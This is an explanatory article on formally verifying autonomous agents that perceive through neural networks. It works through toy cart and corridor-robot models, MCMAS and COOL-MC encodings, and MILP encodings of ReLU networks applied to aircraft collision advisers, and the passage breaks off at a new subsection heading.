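# Model checking agents that perceive through neural networks

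## Agents that see through a neural network, and what a model checker does

Model checking determines, by exhaustive computation, whether a model of a system has a stated property. It dates from the early 1980s, and engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, where people have designed every part. Many robots, vehicles and aircraft now contain a neural network, trained on data rather than written by hand, that turns sensor readings into a value such as "obstacle near". Programmed rules, or a second network, then act on that value. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. They describe the choice between symbolic and learned components as a compromise, since symbolic ones are often easier to verify and learned ones usually scale better. An agent with a perception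 network and programmed rules combines both kinds, so a model checker has to handle them together.

### States, paths and a verdict

A model checker works on a graph. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) defines this graph as a set of states, a transition relation that leads from every state to at least one successor, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. A path is an endless sequence of states, each joined to the next by a transition. The checker determines whether a formula *f* is true at a state *s* of the model *M*, written *M, s* ⊨ *f*.

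In a toy example, a cart rolls along a track towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is a whole number of metres from 0 to 7, and its speed is 0, 1 or 2 metres per step. A perception network outputs "near" when the wall is at most 2 metres away and "clear" otherwise. When the output is "clear", the cart moves 2 metres. When it is "near", the cart moves one metre less than in the previous step, until it stands still. Distance, speed and output together make 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 states. The cart starts 6 or 7 metres from the wall at speed 2, and the property to check is that the distance never reaches 0.

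From 6 metres the cart passes through 4 and 2, slows, and stops 1 metre short of the wall. From 7 metres it does this:

| Step | Distance | Speed | Network output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | clear | move 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | clear | move 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | clear | move 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | near | move 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | near | (crash) |

The verdict is "false", and the table is the counterexample, a run that breaks the property. In his part of the lecture, Clarke says that some people use model checking only to get counterexamples.

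The checker can find the run by searching backwards. It starts with the set of crash states, adds every state that has a transition into the set, and repeats until it finds no new states. Here the set starts with distance 0, then gains 1, 3, 5 and finally 7, which is a starting state. The search always ends on a finite graph. For the branching-time logic described below, Clarke and colleagues give a running time proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the formula.

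The graph can grow exponentially with the number of processes, a problem called state-space explosion. A system of *n* processes with *m* states each may have *m*ⁿ global states, so five such carts on five tracks have 48⁵, about 255 million. By the same lecture's estimate, plain enumeration may be adequate for systems of about a million states. Beyond that, a checker needs compact ways of storing sets of states, or an abstraction, which is a simpler model that leaves out inessential detail.

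### Four kinds of property

Temporal logics extend ordinary logic with operators for time, mainly G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). These logics differ in how they treat the paths that may lead out of a state.

A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula describes a single path, and a model satisfies the formula if every one of its paths does. G ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂) means that two processes are never in their critical sections at once. The cart's requirement, G ¬crash, has the same form.

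Computation tree logic (CTL) puts A, "for all futures", or E, "for some future", in front of each temporal operator. For example, the formula AG EF start means that from any state the system can reach, some continuation leads back to the start, which no LTL formula can express. The cart does not satisfy this formula because it has no reverse gear.

When a system has several agents, we can also ask what some of them can bring about without the others' help. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, treats this question as a game. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F read is true if processor *a* has a strategy that ensures it reads a memory cell whatever the other processors do. The CTL formula EF read is weaker, because it requires only that all the processors could cooperate to let *a* read. In collision avoidance, this is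 the difference between a pilot who can stay clear alone and one who needs the other pilot to cooperate.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) applies when transitions have probabilities, for instance because the cart's wheels slip on one step in fifty. The formula P≥0.99 [F≤10 stopped] means that the cart stops within ten steps with probability at least 0.99. This is a bounded property, meaning that its truth depends only on a fixed number of steps, here ten.

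### Interpreted systems and the perception function

Interpreted systems add to a bare graph an account of which agent has access to which information. In *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, Sergot (2008) gives each agent its own set of states and the environment another. A global state is a tuple (*l*₁, …, *l*ₙ, *l*_E) with one entry for each agent and one for the environment. In his example, a sender transmits one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. The sender has four possible states (the bit is 0 or 1, acknowledged or not) and the receiver has three (it has received 0, 1 or nothing yet). The protocol reaches six of the twelve combinations.

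An agent chooses its actions based only on its own state, so it cannot distinguish between two global states in which its own state is the same. Sergot therefore defines an agent as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every global state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. At 7, 5 and 3 metres, the cart has the same speed and the same network output, so it must take the same action at all three distances, even though that action is fatal at 3 metres.

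Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin introduced interpreted systems in 1985 for agents that people program directly. In 1999, Michael Wooldridge and Alessio Lomuscio gave agents a separate, symbolic perception module. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues replaced the symbolic module with a trained neural network and kept the programmed rules. They call the result a neural interpreted system.

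In their model the state of agent *a* has two parts. The percept is the value that the perception network outputs and the agent stores. The private state is everything else, such as the cart's speed. (Many papers call the two together the agent's local state, though some keep that name for the private part.) The perception function has the form

obs : (own state, environment state) → percept

and a neural network computes it. The agent's own state is among the inputs because what the network should output can depend on what the agent is doing, or on the previous percept. A percept need not describe a scene, either. In the aircraft example that Akintunde and colleagues use, the pilot is the agent and the percept is the advice that a neural collision adviser has just issued.

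One cycle of the system runs in a fixed order:

1. Every agent, and the environment, chooses an action that its rules allow in its current state. All act at the same moment.
2. Each agent updates its private state, which may depend on everyone's actions.
3. The environment updates its state.
4. Each agent's network computes a new percept from the new environment state, the new private state and the old percept.

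At step 2 of its run, the cart perceives "clear" and takes the action "move 2". Its speed stays at 2 and the distance drops from 3 to 1. The network outputs "near" only after this move. If the rules allow several actions in one state, the path branches, and the checker has to follow every branch. Engineers call the repeated cycle of percept, action and changed environment the closed loop.

### What a ReLU network computes

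A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies a simple function to each result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The cart's network needs only one such unit. It computes ReLU(d − 2) from the distance *d*, and the percept is "clear" when the result is above one half. The output is zero for distances up to 2 and rises with slope 1 beyond that. This function is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight pieces joined at corners. Larger networks are also piecewise linear, but in more dimensions. Once we fix which units are positive and which are cut to zero, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is linear on that part of its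 domain. A network with *n* units has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, so the number of pieces is finite, but for 300 units the upper limit is about 10⁹⁰. Most patterns may never occur, but finding out which ones do is hard, because working out what a network can output over a range of inputs is NP-complete, as Kouvaros points out in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*.

### Why a proof about the network is not enough

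Most research on verifying neural networks studies the network by itself, with statements of the form "for all inputs in this range, the output lies in that range". Such a statement doesn't establish that the system using the network is safe. The cart's network provably outputs "near" at every distance of 2 metres or less, as its specification requires, but the cart still hits the wall because that threshold is too low for a speed of 2 and brakes that need two steps. With the threshold at 3 metres, the cart stops in time from both starting points. A network can also give wrong outputs without making the system unsafe. If the cart only ever starts from 6 metres, it is never at 5 or 3 metres, so wrong outputs at those distances would do no harm.

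The same gap appears in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each second, it issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Its designers first computed a very large lookup table, and a later proposal compressed an early prototype of that table about a thousandfold into 45 ReLU networks, which became a standard test for verification tools. One much-studied property requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that such properties cover only a single run of a network, leaving out how the aircraft moves in response and what the networks will advise a second later.

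Bak and Tran therefore checked the closed loop. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They divided the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, into about 1.27 million parts and searched backwards from each. The search usually found a collision in under a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn that brought it back.

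Random testing would have found little of this. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran counted an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical gap between them was closing. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

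### What a verdict covers

A method is sound if whatever it proves is true of the model, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. With neural networks, the model often differs slightly from the real system. Bak and Tran round the aircraft's position, speed and heading to a grid before the network runs. When they restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. They warn that this proof does not carry over to the original networks. The collisions they found do carry over, because they replayed each one without rounding. Because the analysis makes favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors, a collision is stronger evidence that the system is unsafe, but a safety proof is worth less.

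An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and perhaps more. If the model is safe, so is the system, but checking it can raise false alarms. For example, if an analyst of the repaired cart, with its threshold at 3 metres, cannot establish what the network outputs at exactly 3 metres, the analyst allows both values. The model then contains a crash that the real cart can never have, and the analyst must either refine the model or give up without a verdict. Such a method is sound but incomplete. It may still be the only one that finishes, because incomplete methods for networks, which over-approximate the ReLU function, scale better than complete ones, as Kouvaros notes. He adds that for closed loops with neural components, even whether the system ever reaches a certain state is undecidable, so no method can settle every case. The question becomes decidable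 if the number of steps is limited.

### Three ways to put a network into a temporal model

A model checker needs transitions between states, but a trained network is a list of weights. If the environment has finitely many states, one can run the network once on each state and store the outputs in a table, after which the network's size and architecture hardly matter. Rounding the network's inputs makes this possible for continuous systems too, which is why Bak and Tran compare their rounded controller to a large lookup table, but the number of entries multiplies with every added input.

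If the states have to stay continuous, one can still encode a ReLU network exactly, because it is piecewise linear. The encoding uses linear constraints, with extra integer variables that select the piece. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the constraints for all steps of a run at once. The amount of computation grows with the number of units and steps.

Neither way helps much when the input is a camera image, because nobody can write down the function that maps an aeroplane's position on a taxiway to the pixels in its camera. Instead, one can count, over many images, how often the network outputs each value for each true state. These frequencies replace the network in the model as transition probabilities. The model checker then returns a probability instead of a yes or no, and the accuracy of that probability depends on the images used for the counts.

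## Robots in a corridor: writing the network into a finite model as a table

A table of its outputs is the simplest way to bring a trained network into a finite model. The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Several robots drive from left to right along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a wall after cell 9. The environment holds their positions. Each robot has one private variable, its mode, which is fast or slow, and one percept, which is "clear", "near" or "blocked". The rules for acting are short:

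- On "clear", a fast robot moves two cells (the action "run"). A slow robot moves one cell ("step") and becomes fast.
- On "near", a robot moves one cell and becomes slow.
- On "blocked", a robot stays where it is ("stop") and becomes slow.

The perception network receives a distance reading, which depends only on how many cells are free between the robot and the next robot or the wall. That number can be anything from 0 to 9, so ten runs of the network are enough:

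| Free cells ahead | Network output |
|---|---|
| 0 | blocked |
| 1 | near |
| 2 to 9 | clear |

The network would need 20 runs if it also received the robot's mode, and 100,000 if its output could depend on where each of five robots stands.

Suppose that two robots start in cells 0 and 4, both fast. Nothing is left to chance or choice, so the system has a single run:

| Step | Robot 1 | Percept | Robot 2 | Percept |
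|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 0, fast | clear | cell 4, fast | clear |
| 1 | cell 2, fast | clear | cell 6, fast | clear |
| 2 | cell 4, fast | clear | cell 8, fast | near |
| 3 | cell 6, fast | clear | cell 9, slow | blocked |
| 4 | cell 8, fast | blocked | cell 9, slow | blocked |
| 5 | cell 8, slow | blocked | cell 9, slow | blocked |

After step 5 nothing changes any more, and the robots have never shared a cell.

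### The table in the language of MCMAS

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems from SAIL, a laboratory at Imperial College London. Its input language, ISPL, follows the interpreted systems of the previous section closely. Each agent has variables, actions, a "protocol" that lists the actions it may take in each state, and an "evolution" that describes how its variables change. According to the manual, SAIL's *MCMAS v1.2.2*, a variable can be Boolean, a choice from a list of names, or a whole number between two bounds. Network weights don't fit into any of these, but positions and percepts do. These are some of the lines for the corridor (a double dash starts a comment):

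```
Semantics=SingleAssignment;

Agent Environment
  Vars:
    pos1 : 0..9;
    pos2 : 0..9;
    see1 : {clear, near, blocked};
    -- see2 likewise
  end Vars
  -- ...
  Evolution:
    pos1=pos1+2 if Robot1.Action=run;
    see1=blocked if pos1=6 and pos2=9 and
         Robot1.Action=run and Robot2.Action=stop;
    -- ...
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Robot1
  Lobsvars = {see1};
  Vars:
    mode : {fast, slow};
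  end Vars
  Actions = {run, step, stop};
  Protocol:
    Environment.see1=clear and mode=fast : {run};
    Environment.see1=blocked : {stop};
    Other : {step};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    mode=fast if Environment.see1=clear;
    mode=slow if !(Environment.see1=clear);
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The line for `see1` is one entry of the table, and it produces the percept at step 4 of the run. It specifies the old positions and both robots' actions because conditions in ISPL refer to the old values of variables, whereas the percept has to match the new positions. A script can run the network and print these lines, at most 900 for each robot (100 pairs of positions times nine pairs of actions). The first line of the file is needed because MCMAS by default carries out only one line of an agent's evolution per step, which would prevent the position and the percept from changing together.

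In the listing, the keyword `Lobsvars` gives Robot1 access to its percept and to nothing else in the environment. The restriction matters because MCMAS also checks formulas about what agents know, and it defines an agent's knowledge by everything the agent can read. If Robot1 read `pos1` and `pos2` directly and had the table in its protocol, the model would be shorter, and `AG behind`, the requirement that robot 1 stays behind robot 2, would get the same verdict. But Robot1 would then count as knowing the positions exactly, when all it has is one of three percepts.

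MCMAS encodes each state as a string of bits. Rather than listing states one by one, it stores a set of states as an ordered binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits that merges identical parts. The set of all states in which five robots are all slow needs only five questions, however many states it contains. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, found that such diagrams clearly outperformed explicit lists when checking ATL*, a more expressive version of ATL. They still name MCMAS as the tool for ATL itself. SAIL's *Software* page lists MCMAS beside several newer tools for agents with neural networks. These newer tools encode the network's weights and need no table.

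### Counting the states

One robot has ten possible positions and two modes, which makes 20 combinations, and *n* robots have 20ⁿ. The ISPL file also declares variables for the percepts, but they don't increase this number because the positions determine each percept through the table. So two robots have at most 400 global states, and five have at most 3.2 million.

The count changes if the same positions and modes can occur with different percepts. This happens when the sensor is noisy or when the network takes its own previous output as an input, for instance to keep outputting "near" until three cells are free. With two free cells ahead, such a robot may perceive "near" or "clear" depending on how it got there, and the model needs a separate state for each case. Each robot then has up to 60 combinations, and the bound is 60ⁿ.

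| Robots | Cells | Percept fixed by the current state | Percept noisy or dependent on the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 100 | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 million | 777.6 million |
| 5 | 100 | 320 billion | 78 trillion |

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Making the grid ten times finer multiplies the count by ten for one robot, which is manageable, but by 100,000 for five. Storing percepts multiplies it by three for each robot, or by 243 for five. The model doesn't need to store percepts if the noise at each step is independent of the past and no formula mentions them, because a single transition can then draw the percept and carry out the resulting move.

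All these figures are upper bounds. The run above visits 6 of the 400 states. In the manual's version of the bit-transmission example from the previous section, the variables allow 48 combinations, and SAIL reports that MCMAS reaches 18 of them.

### Why pixels stay out of the state

If the robots used cameras and each pixel were a variable, the model would generally be too large even for decision diagrams. A grey-scale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² values. A more basic obstacle is that the model would need a rule for which picture follows which. The only practical rule goes through the positions, since the robots move and the camera then records the new scene.

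The model can therefore leave out the images. Someone places the robots in each combination of cells, takes a photograph, runs the network on it and enters the output in the table. The table is exact only if each combination always yields the same photograph. If the light changes or the lens gets dirty, the photographs vary and the percept becomes noisy. Its error rates then have to be estimated from test images, as with the taxiing aeroplane below.

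### A cell is not a point

The corridor table has a similar weakness even with a perfect distance sensor, because it describes robots standing exactly in the middle of their cells. Suppose each cell is one metre long and robot 2 is parked in cell 9, with its back at the 9-metre mark. Robot 1's front is at *x* metres, "run" moves it exactly 2 metres, and "step" moves it exactly 1. Ideally, the network would switch from "near" to "clear" when 2 metres are free. Suppose the trained network instead switches at 1.9 metres, and outputs "blocked" at 1 metre or less.

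In the middle of cell 7, at 7.5 metres, robot 1 has 1.5 metres free and the network outputs "near", as in the table. At 7.05 metres it has 1.95 metres free, and the network outputs "clear". A fast robot that starts at 1.05 metres moves to 3.05, 5.05 and 7.05, perceives "clear", and runs into robot 2. One that starts at 1.5 metres stops safely at 8.5. A model built from the middles of the cells includes only the run that starts at 1.5 metres, so the checker would report that the corridor is safe. Bak and Tran warned of the same problem with their rounded collision adviser.

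The remedy is to find every percept that is possible anywhere in the cell and to let the model choose among them:

| Free cells ahead | Possible percepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | blocked |
| 1 | near or clear |
| 2 to 9 | clear |

In ISPL, the environment can represent the choice with one action for each way of settling a doubtful entry. Its protocol allows all of these actions, so MCMAS explores every branch. One branch now leads from cell 7 into cell 9, so MCMAS finds the crash. The new model is an over-approximation, so a verdict of "safe" would also hold for the real corridor.

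The finite model can raise false alarms. Suppose a docking guide makes every robot start within 20 centimetres of the middle of a cell. All moves are whole metres, so a robot in cell 7 is always between 7.3 and 7.7 metres, where the network outputs "near", and no crash is possible. The model still contains the crash because it records only that the robot is in cell 7, not that it can't be at the cell's edge. The analyst can find the mistake by trying to replay the counterexample with exact positions, but that alone doesn't prove the corridor safe.

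We can get the proof by cutting every cell into ten slices of 10 centimetres. In each slice of cell 7 that a guided robot can occupy, the only percept is "near", so the false alarm disappears. Each robot then has a hundred positions instead of ten, and the model for two robots has 40,000 states instead of 400. Cutting only where the network's output changes, here at 7.1 metres, would add fewer states. The section on two parking cars does this with regions computed exactly from the network.

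The example also simplifies finding the possible percepts, because we know where the switch is. For a trained network, finding them is the NP-complete problem from the previous section, and an approximate method may list percepts that never occur, which adds false alarms.

### Building only the states that occur

Filling in the whole table is wasteful if the robots visit only 6 of 400 states. The alternative is to run the network only when the checker reaches a new state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that works this way. The tool connects a trained network to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as a decade old, fast, and easy to combine with other programs through Python.

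The user describes the environment in the PRISM language, in commands of this kind:

```
[run] free=3 -> 0.9:(free'=1) + 0.1:(free'=2);
```

With three free cells ahead, the action "run" leaves one free cell with probability 0.9, and two with probability 0.1 because the wheels slip. A model in which an agent picks an action and chance then determines the next state is a Markov decision process. COOL-MC builds the part of it that the trained agent can reach:

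1. It starts from the initial state and runs the network there to get an action.
2. It adds only the states to which this action can lead, with their probabilities.
3. It repeats this for every new state until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the result to Storm. Since the network has settled every choice, the result is a Markov chain, in which only chance remains, and Storm computes the probability that the property holds.

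The networks in these studies output an action directly. For a corridor robot, step 1 would instead run the perception network and then apply the programmed rule, and nothing else would change. But COOL-MC requires the agent's action to depend only on the current state. A robot that uses its previous percept meets this condition only if that percept is part of the state, which brings back the factor of three.

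How much this saves depends on the environment:

| Environment | States in the full model | States reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s |
| Repair of three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 s |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 min |
| The same, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed |

The taxi and obstacle figures are from Gross and colleagues, who used a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On the obstacle grid, building the model on demand saves hardly any states. One million is exactly the number of ways to place three objects on 100 cells, so every placement of the agent and the two obstacles remained reachable, presumably because the obstacles move at random. But the number of transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough to make it possible to check a model that had exhausted Storm's memory.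 On a 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC built the model in almost two hours, but the check then failed.

In the more recent bridge example, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 units to decide each year which of three bridges to repair from a shared budget. Under the trained network, the probability that some bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55%, although a perfect policy would bring it to zero. The bridges' decay rates are made up, so we can infer little about real bridges from this percentage. The example is still a fair demonstration of the method, because an exact computation could measure a flaw that training had left.

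COOL-MC can make inputs coarser in two ways. The first replaces a range of values with one representative before the network runs. Gross did this with the condition of the first bridge, reducing a scale of ten grades to three, and the failure probability moved only from 3.547% to 3.542%. This result is exact, but it describes a different agent with a blunter sensor. The second way, called feature abstraction, is the counterpart of the cell-wise table. It groups values and allows every action that the network chooses for any value in the group. Storm then returns a best and a worst case, and the original agent lies between them, so only this second way supports a claim about the network as trained. Gross and colleagues applied it to a taxi without an exact fuel gauge, and the two bounds moved closer together as they grouped fewer fuel levels.

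A full model fails soonest when there are several agents. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, Gross (2025) gave every agent its own network and let the agents move one at a time. In a simple gambling game, the largest full model that fitted into memory had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states. Building the model on demand worked for more than 100 agents. With 100 agents, the reachable model had only 100 states but took 296 seconds, about three seconds per state, because the time for each query rises with the number of agents. In another game, closer to the corridor, three agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid. COOL-MC reached 199 states in 47 seconds and found that the agents collide with probability 0.36.

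### Querying a language model in every state

Because the method treats the network as a black box, the network can also be a large language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, described each state in a short text that asked the model for an action. A small program read the action from the reply, and COOL-MC then proceeded as before. They tested five open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on an ordinary computer, using a fixed random seed so that the same text always produced the same reply.

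One task was to cross a frozen lake of 16 cells to the far corner without falling into a hole, on ice where two moves out of three go sideways. Four of the models fell in with probability 0.96 or more, against 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in because it stayed within four states, too few to reach the far corner, which is at least six moves away. Checking the probability of reaching the goal would have revealed this failure.

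These were small models, and much stronger ones exist now, so the running times are more informative than the scores. In a simplified stock market, Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds to reach 691 states, roughly one second per state, whereas the small trained network took less than half a second for its 130 states. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, and did not finish the stock market within the five-hour limit. At one second per state, the 3.2 million states of five corridor robots would take 37 days. The verdict also covers only one model with one seed, one wording of the prompt and one program for reading the reply.

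Assuming nothing about the replies removes the need for queries. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, mentions finite models that embed the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which may return any answer. This is the coarsest possible over-approximation, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* does not single it out as one. In the corridor, it would allow all three percepts everywhere, and the checker would immediately find a crash. The approach is useful where the surrounding rules keep the system safe whatever the language model returns.

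A newer method uses the language model only to build the network. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the weights of a small network directly as numbers, without training. COOL-MC then ran that network in every reachable state, which takes little compute. If the property failed, the language model received the result and revised the weights. The full models had up to 16,496 states. In all 18 runs, on three tasks, the first network already achieved the best possible probability.

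The same experiments show that a table's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the agent meets its requirements. In a taxi task, one network chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both of its jobs with probability 1, because its mistakes did not affect the outcome from the starting state. Another network chose optimally in 37.9% of the states and met a stricter requirement with probability 1, that the taxi never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. After the language model corrected this network against a list of optimal actions, it chose optimally in 98.4% of the states, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One further round of correction, using the checker's result, restored the probability to 1.

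Gross also took six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them, unchanged, on three. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. All six had passed the original check, which ends when the second job is done and so does not cover what the taxi does afterwards.

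## Two aircraft with neural collision advisers: encoding the network exactly

In the paper that introduced neural interpreted systems, Akintunde and colleagues modelled two aircraft that each carry a neural collision adviser. Altitude and climb rate vary continuously, so the possible states can't be listed in a finite table, and a difference of a few feet can determine whether the aircraft pass at a safe distance. The researchers therefore encoded the networks exactly, as linear constraints for a solver.

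### The full definition

An agent *a* in a neural interpreted system has the private state, percept and perception function described in the first section. The perception function may combine several ReLU networks. The full definition adds three components:

- a finite set of actions Actₐ
- a protocol protₐ, which lists the actions that the agent may take in each of its states, always at least one
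- a transition function trₐ, which gives the next private state, based on the agent's current state and everyone's actions

The environment has states, actions, a protocol and a transition function, but no percept. The rest of the system is a set *I* of initial global states and a labelling *V* that specifies in which global states each basic fact is true.

The corridor robots would fit this definition too, but private states, percepts and environment states may now be lists of real numbers, so there can be infinitely many of them. The definition requires every function to be piecewise linear and *I* to be described by linear constraints. If the physics is not piecewise linear, the analyst approximates it as closely as needed with piecewise-linear functions, and the verdict then applies to the approximation. There are still finitely many actions, so each state still has finitely many successors.

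### Two pilots with nine networks each

The adviser is VerticalCAS, a research prototype that tells pilots to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu tells them to turn. VerticalCAS is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In earlier studies, only one aircraft (the ownship) had the adviser, and the other (the intruder) flew level. Akintunde and colleagues gave both aircraft an adviser and let both climb and descend.

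Every second, each adviser issues one of nine advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", a climb or descent of at least 1,500, or a strengthened climb or descent of at least 1,500 or 2,500. (The papers give these rates in feet per second, which would be supersonic. They presumably mean feet per minute, the usual unit in aviation.) The parts of the definition correspond to the aircraft as follows:

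| Part of the definition | In the aircraft model |
|---|---|
| Environment state | height *h* of the intruder above the ownship, both climb rates, and the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally |
| Private state | the pilot's own climb rate |
| Percept | the last advisory |
| Actions | eleven accelerations, from −11.7 to 11.7 feet per second squared |
| Protocol | no acceleration if the climb rate already complies with the advisory, otherwise one of those that the advisory permits |
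| Perception function | nine networks, one for each previous advisory |

Each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 ReLU units, and nine outputs, one score for each advisory. The adviser selects the network for the previous advisory, runs it, and issues the advisory with the highest score. The intruder's adviser receives the same situation from the intruder's side, with the sign of *h* reversed and the two climb rates swapped.

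With time steps of one second, the new height difference is

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*_own − *v*_int) − ½ (*a*_own − *a*_int)

where *v* is a climb rate and *a* an acceleration. Suppose that the intruder is 50 feet above the ownship and climbing at 5 feet per second, while the ownship descends at 5 feet per second. If neither pilot accelerates, *h*′ = 50 − (−5 − 5) = 60 feet. If each pilot accelerates away from the other at 9.33 feet per second squared, *h*′ is 69.33 feet, and the climb rates change to −14.33 and 14.33. In both cases τ falls by one second, and the two advisers then compute new advisories from the new state.

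### What a grid would need

We could still try to cut this space into cells and use a table. In the model, *h* ranges from −3,000 to 3,000, each climb rate from −2,500 to 2,500, and τ from 0 to 40. With steps of 100 for the height and the climb rates and steps of 1 for time, the number of states is

61 × 51 × 51 × 41 × 9 × 9 ≈ 527 million

where the two nines are the possible last advisories. Halving the steps of 100 raises the number to about 4.1 billion. Even that is far too coarse. At 5 feet per second an aircraft takes ten seconds to cross a cell 50 feet high, and the property to check depends on whether the gap is just over or just under 100 feet. Steps of one foot and one foot per second would give about 500 trillion states, and for every cell the analyst would also have to find all the advisories that the networks can issue anywhere inside it.

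### One ReLU unit as four inequalities

The alternative keeps the numbers continuous and uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies use MILPs to find the cheapest schedule or route, but here the solver only has to determine whether any solution exists.

The ReLU function *x* = max(0, *z*) is not linear. But if we know that *z* lies between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*, we can describe the function exactly with four inequalities and a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

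*x* ≥ 0  *x* ≥ *z*  *x* ≤ *u*δ  *x* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − δ)

The cart from the first section has a single unit with *z* = *d* − 2, where the distance *d* is between 0 and 7 metres, so *l* = −2 and *u* = 5. At 3 metres, *z* is 1. If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities become *x* ≥ 1 and *x* ≤ 1, so *x* = 1, which is correct. If δ = 0, the third inequality requires *x* ≤ 0, which contradicts *x* ≥ 1. At 1 metre, *z* is −1, only δ = 0 works, and *x* is 0. The binary variable indicates which straight piece of the function applies. A whole network needs four such inequalities for each unit, plus linear equations for the weights, so the program grows in proportion to the network's size.

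The bounds *l* and *u* have a large effect on the running time. A solver usually begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a relaxed problem that is easy to solve. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver sets one binary variable to 0 and to 1 in turn, and tries again in each case. At 2 metres, where *z* = 0 and the correct output is 0, the relaxed cart problem with δ = ½ allows any *x* from 0 to 1. With loose bounds of −100 and 100, it would allow any *x* from 0 to 50, and the solver would have to split more cases. If we know that the cart is between 4 and 7 metres away, *z* is always positive, so δ must be 1 and the solver doesn't need to try both values. The later tools therefore compute bounds on the input of every unit before they call the solver.

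### Joining the time steps

To follow a system over several steps, one writes a copy of the constraints for each step and sets the new state in each copy equal to the old state in the next. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* for a single agent that makes no choices, a network trained to balance a pendulum by applying a turning force. The starting state is an unknown within a given range, so one program covers every run that begins in that range. Their tool, NSVerify, passes the program to the commercial solver Gurobi. Because the pendulum's equations contain a sine, they trained more ReLU networks to imitate sine and cosine, and encoded those in the same way.

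NSVerify found a flaw in the first step. When the pendulum was leaning slightly to the left and turning further left at 0.165 radians per second, the trained network pushed it weakly to the left, and the speed rose to 0.200. With the true sine in place of the imitation, the speed rises to 0.204, so the flaw is real. NSVerify also proved that the mirror-image mistake does not occur on the right. The controller was therefore not symmetric, although the task is. The 2018 paper suggests that bias in the training data or an unwanted effect of the training algorithm may be the cause.

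Encoding one step of the pendulum took 1,214 constraints and 975 variables, 246 of them binary, and *n* steps took about *n* times as many. The running time increased much faster. Determining whether the pendulum could still lean more than 1.8 degrees to the right took Gurobi 0.06 seconds for one step, 8 seconds for five and 83 seconds for eight.

### A pilot who may choose

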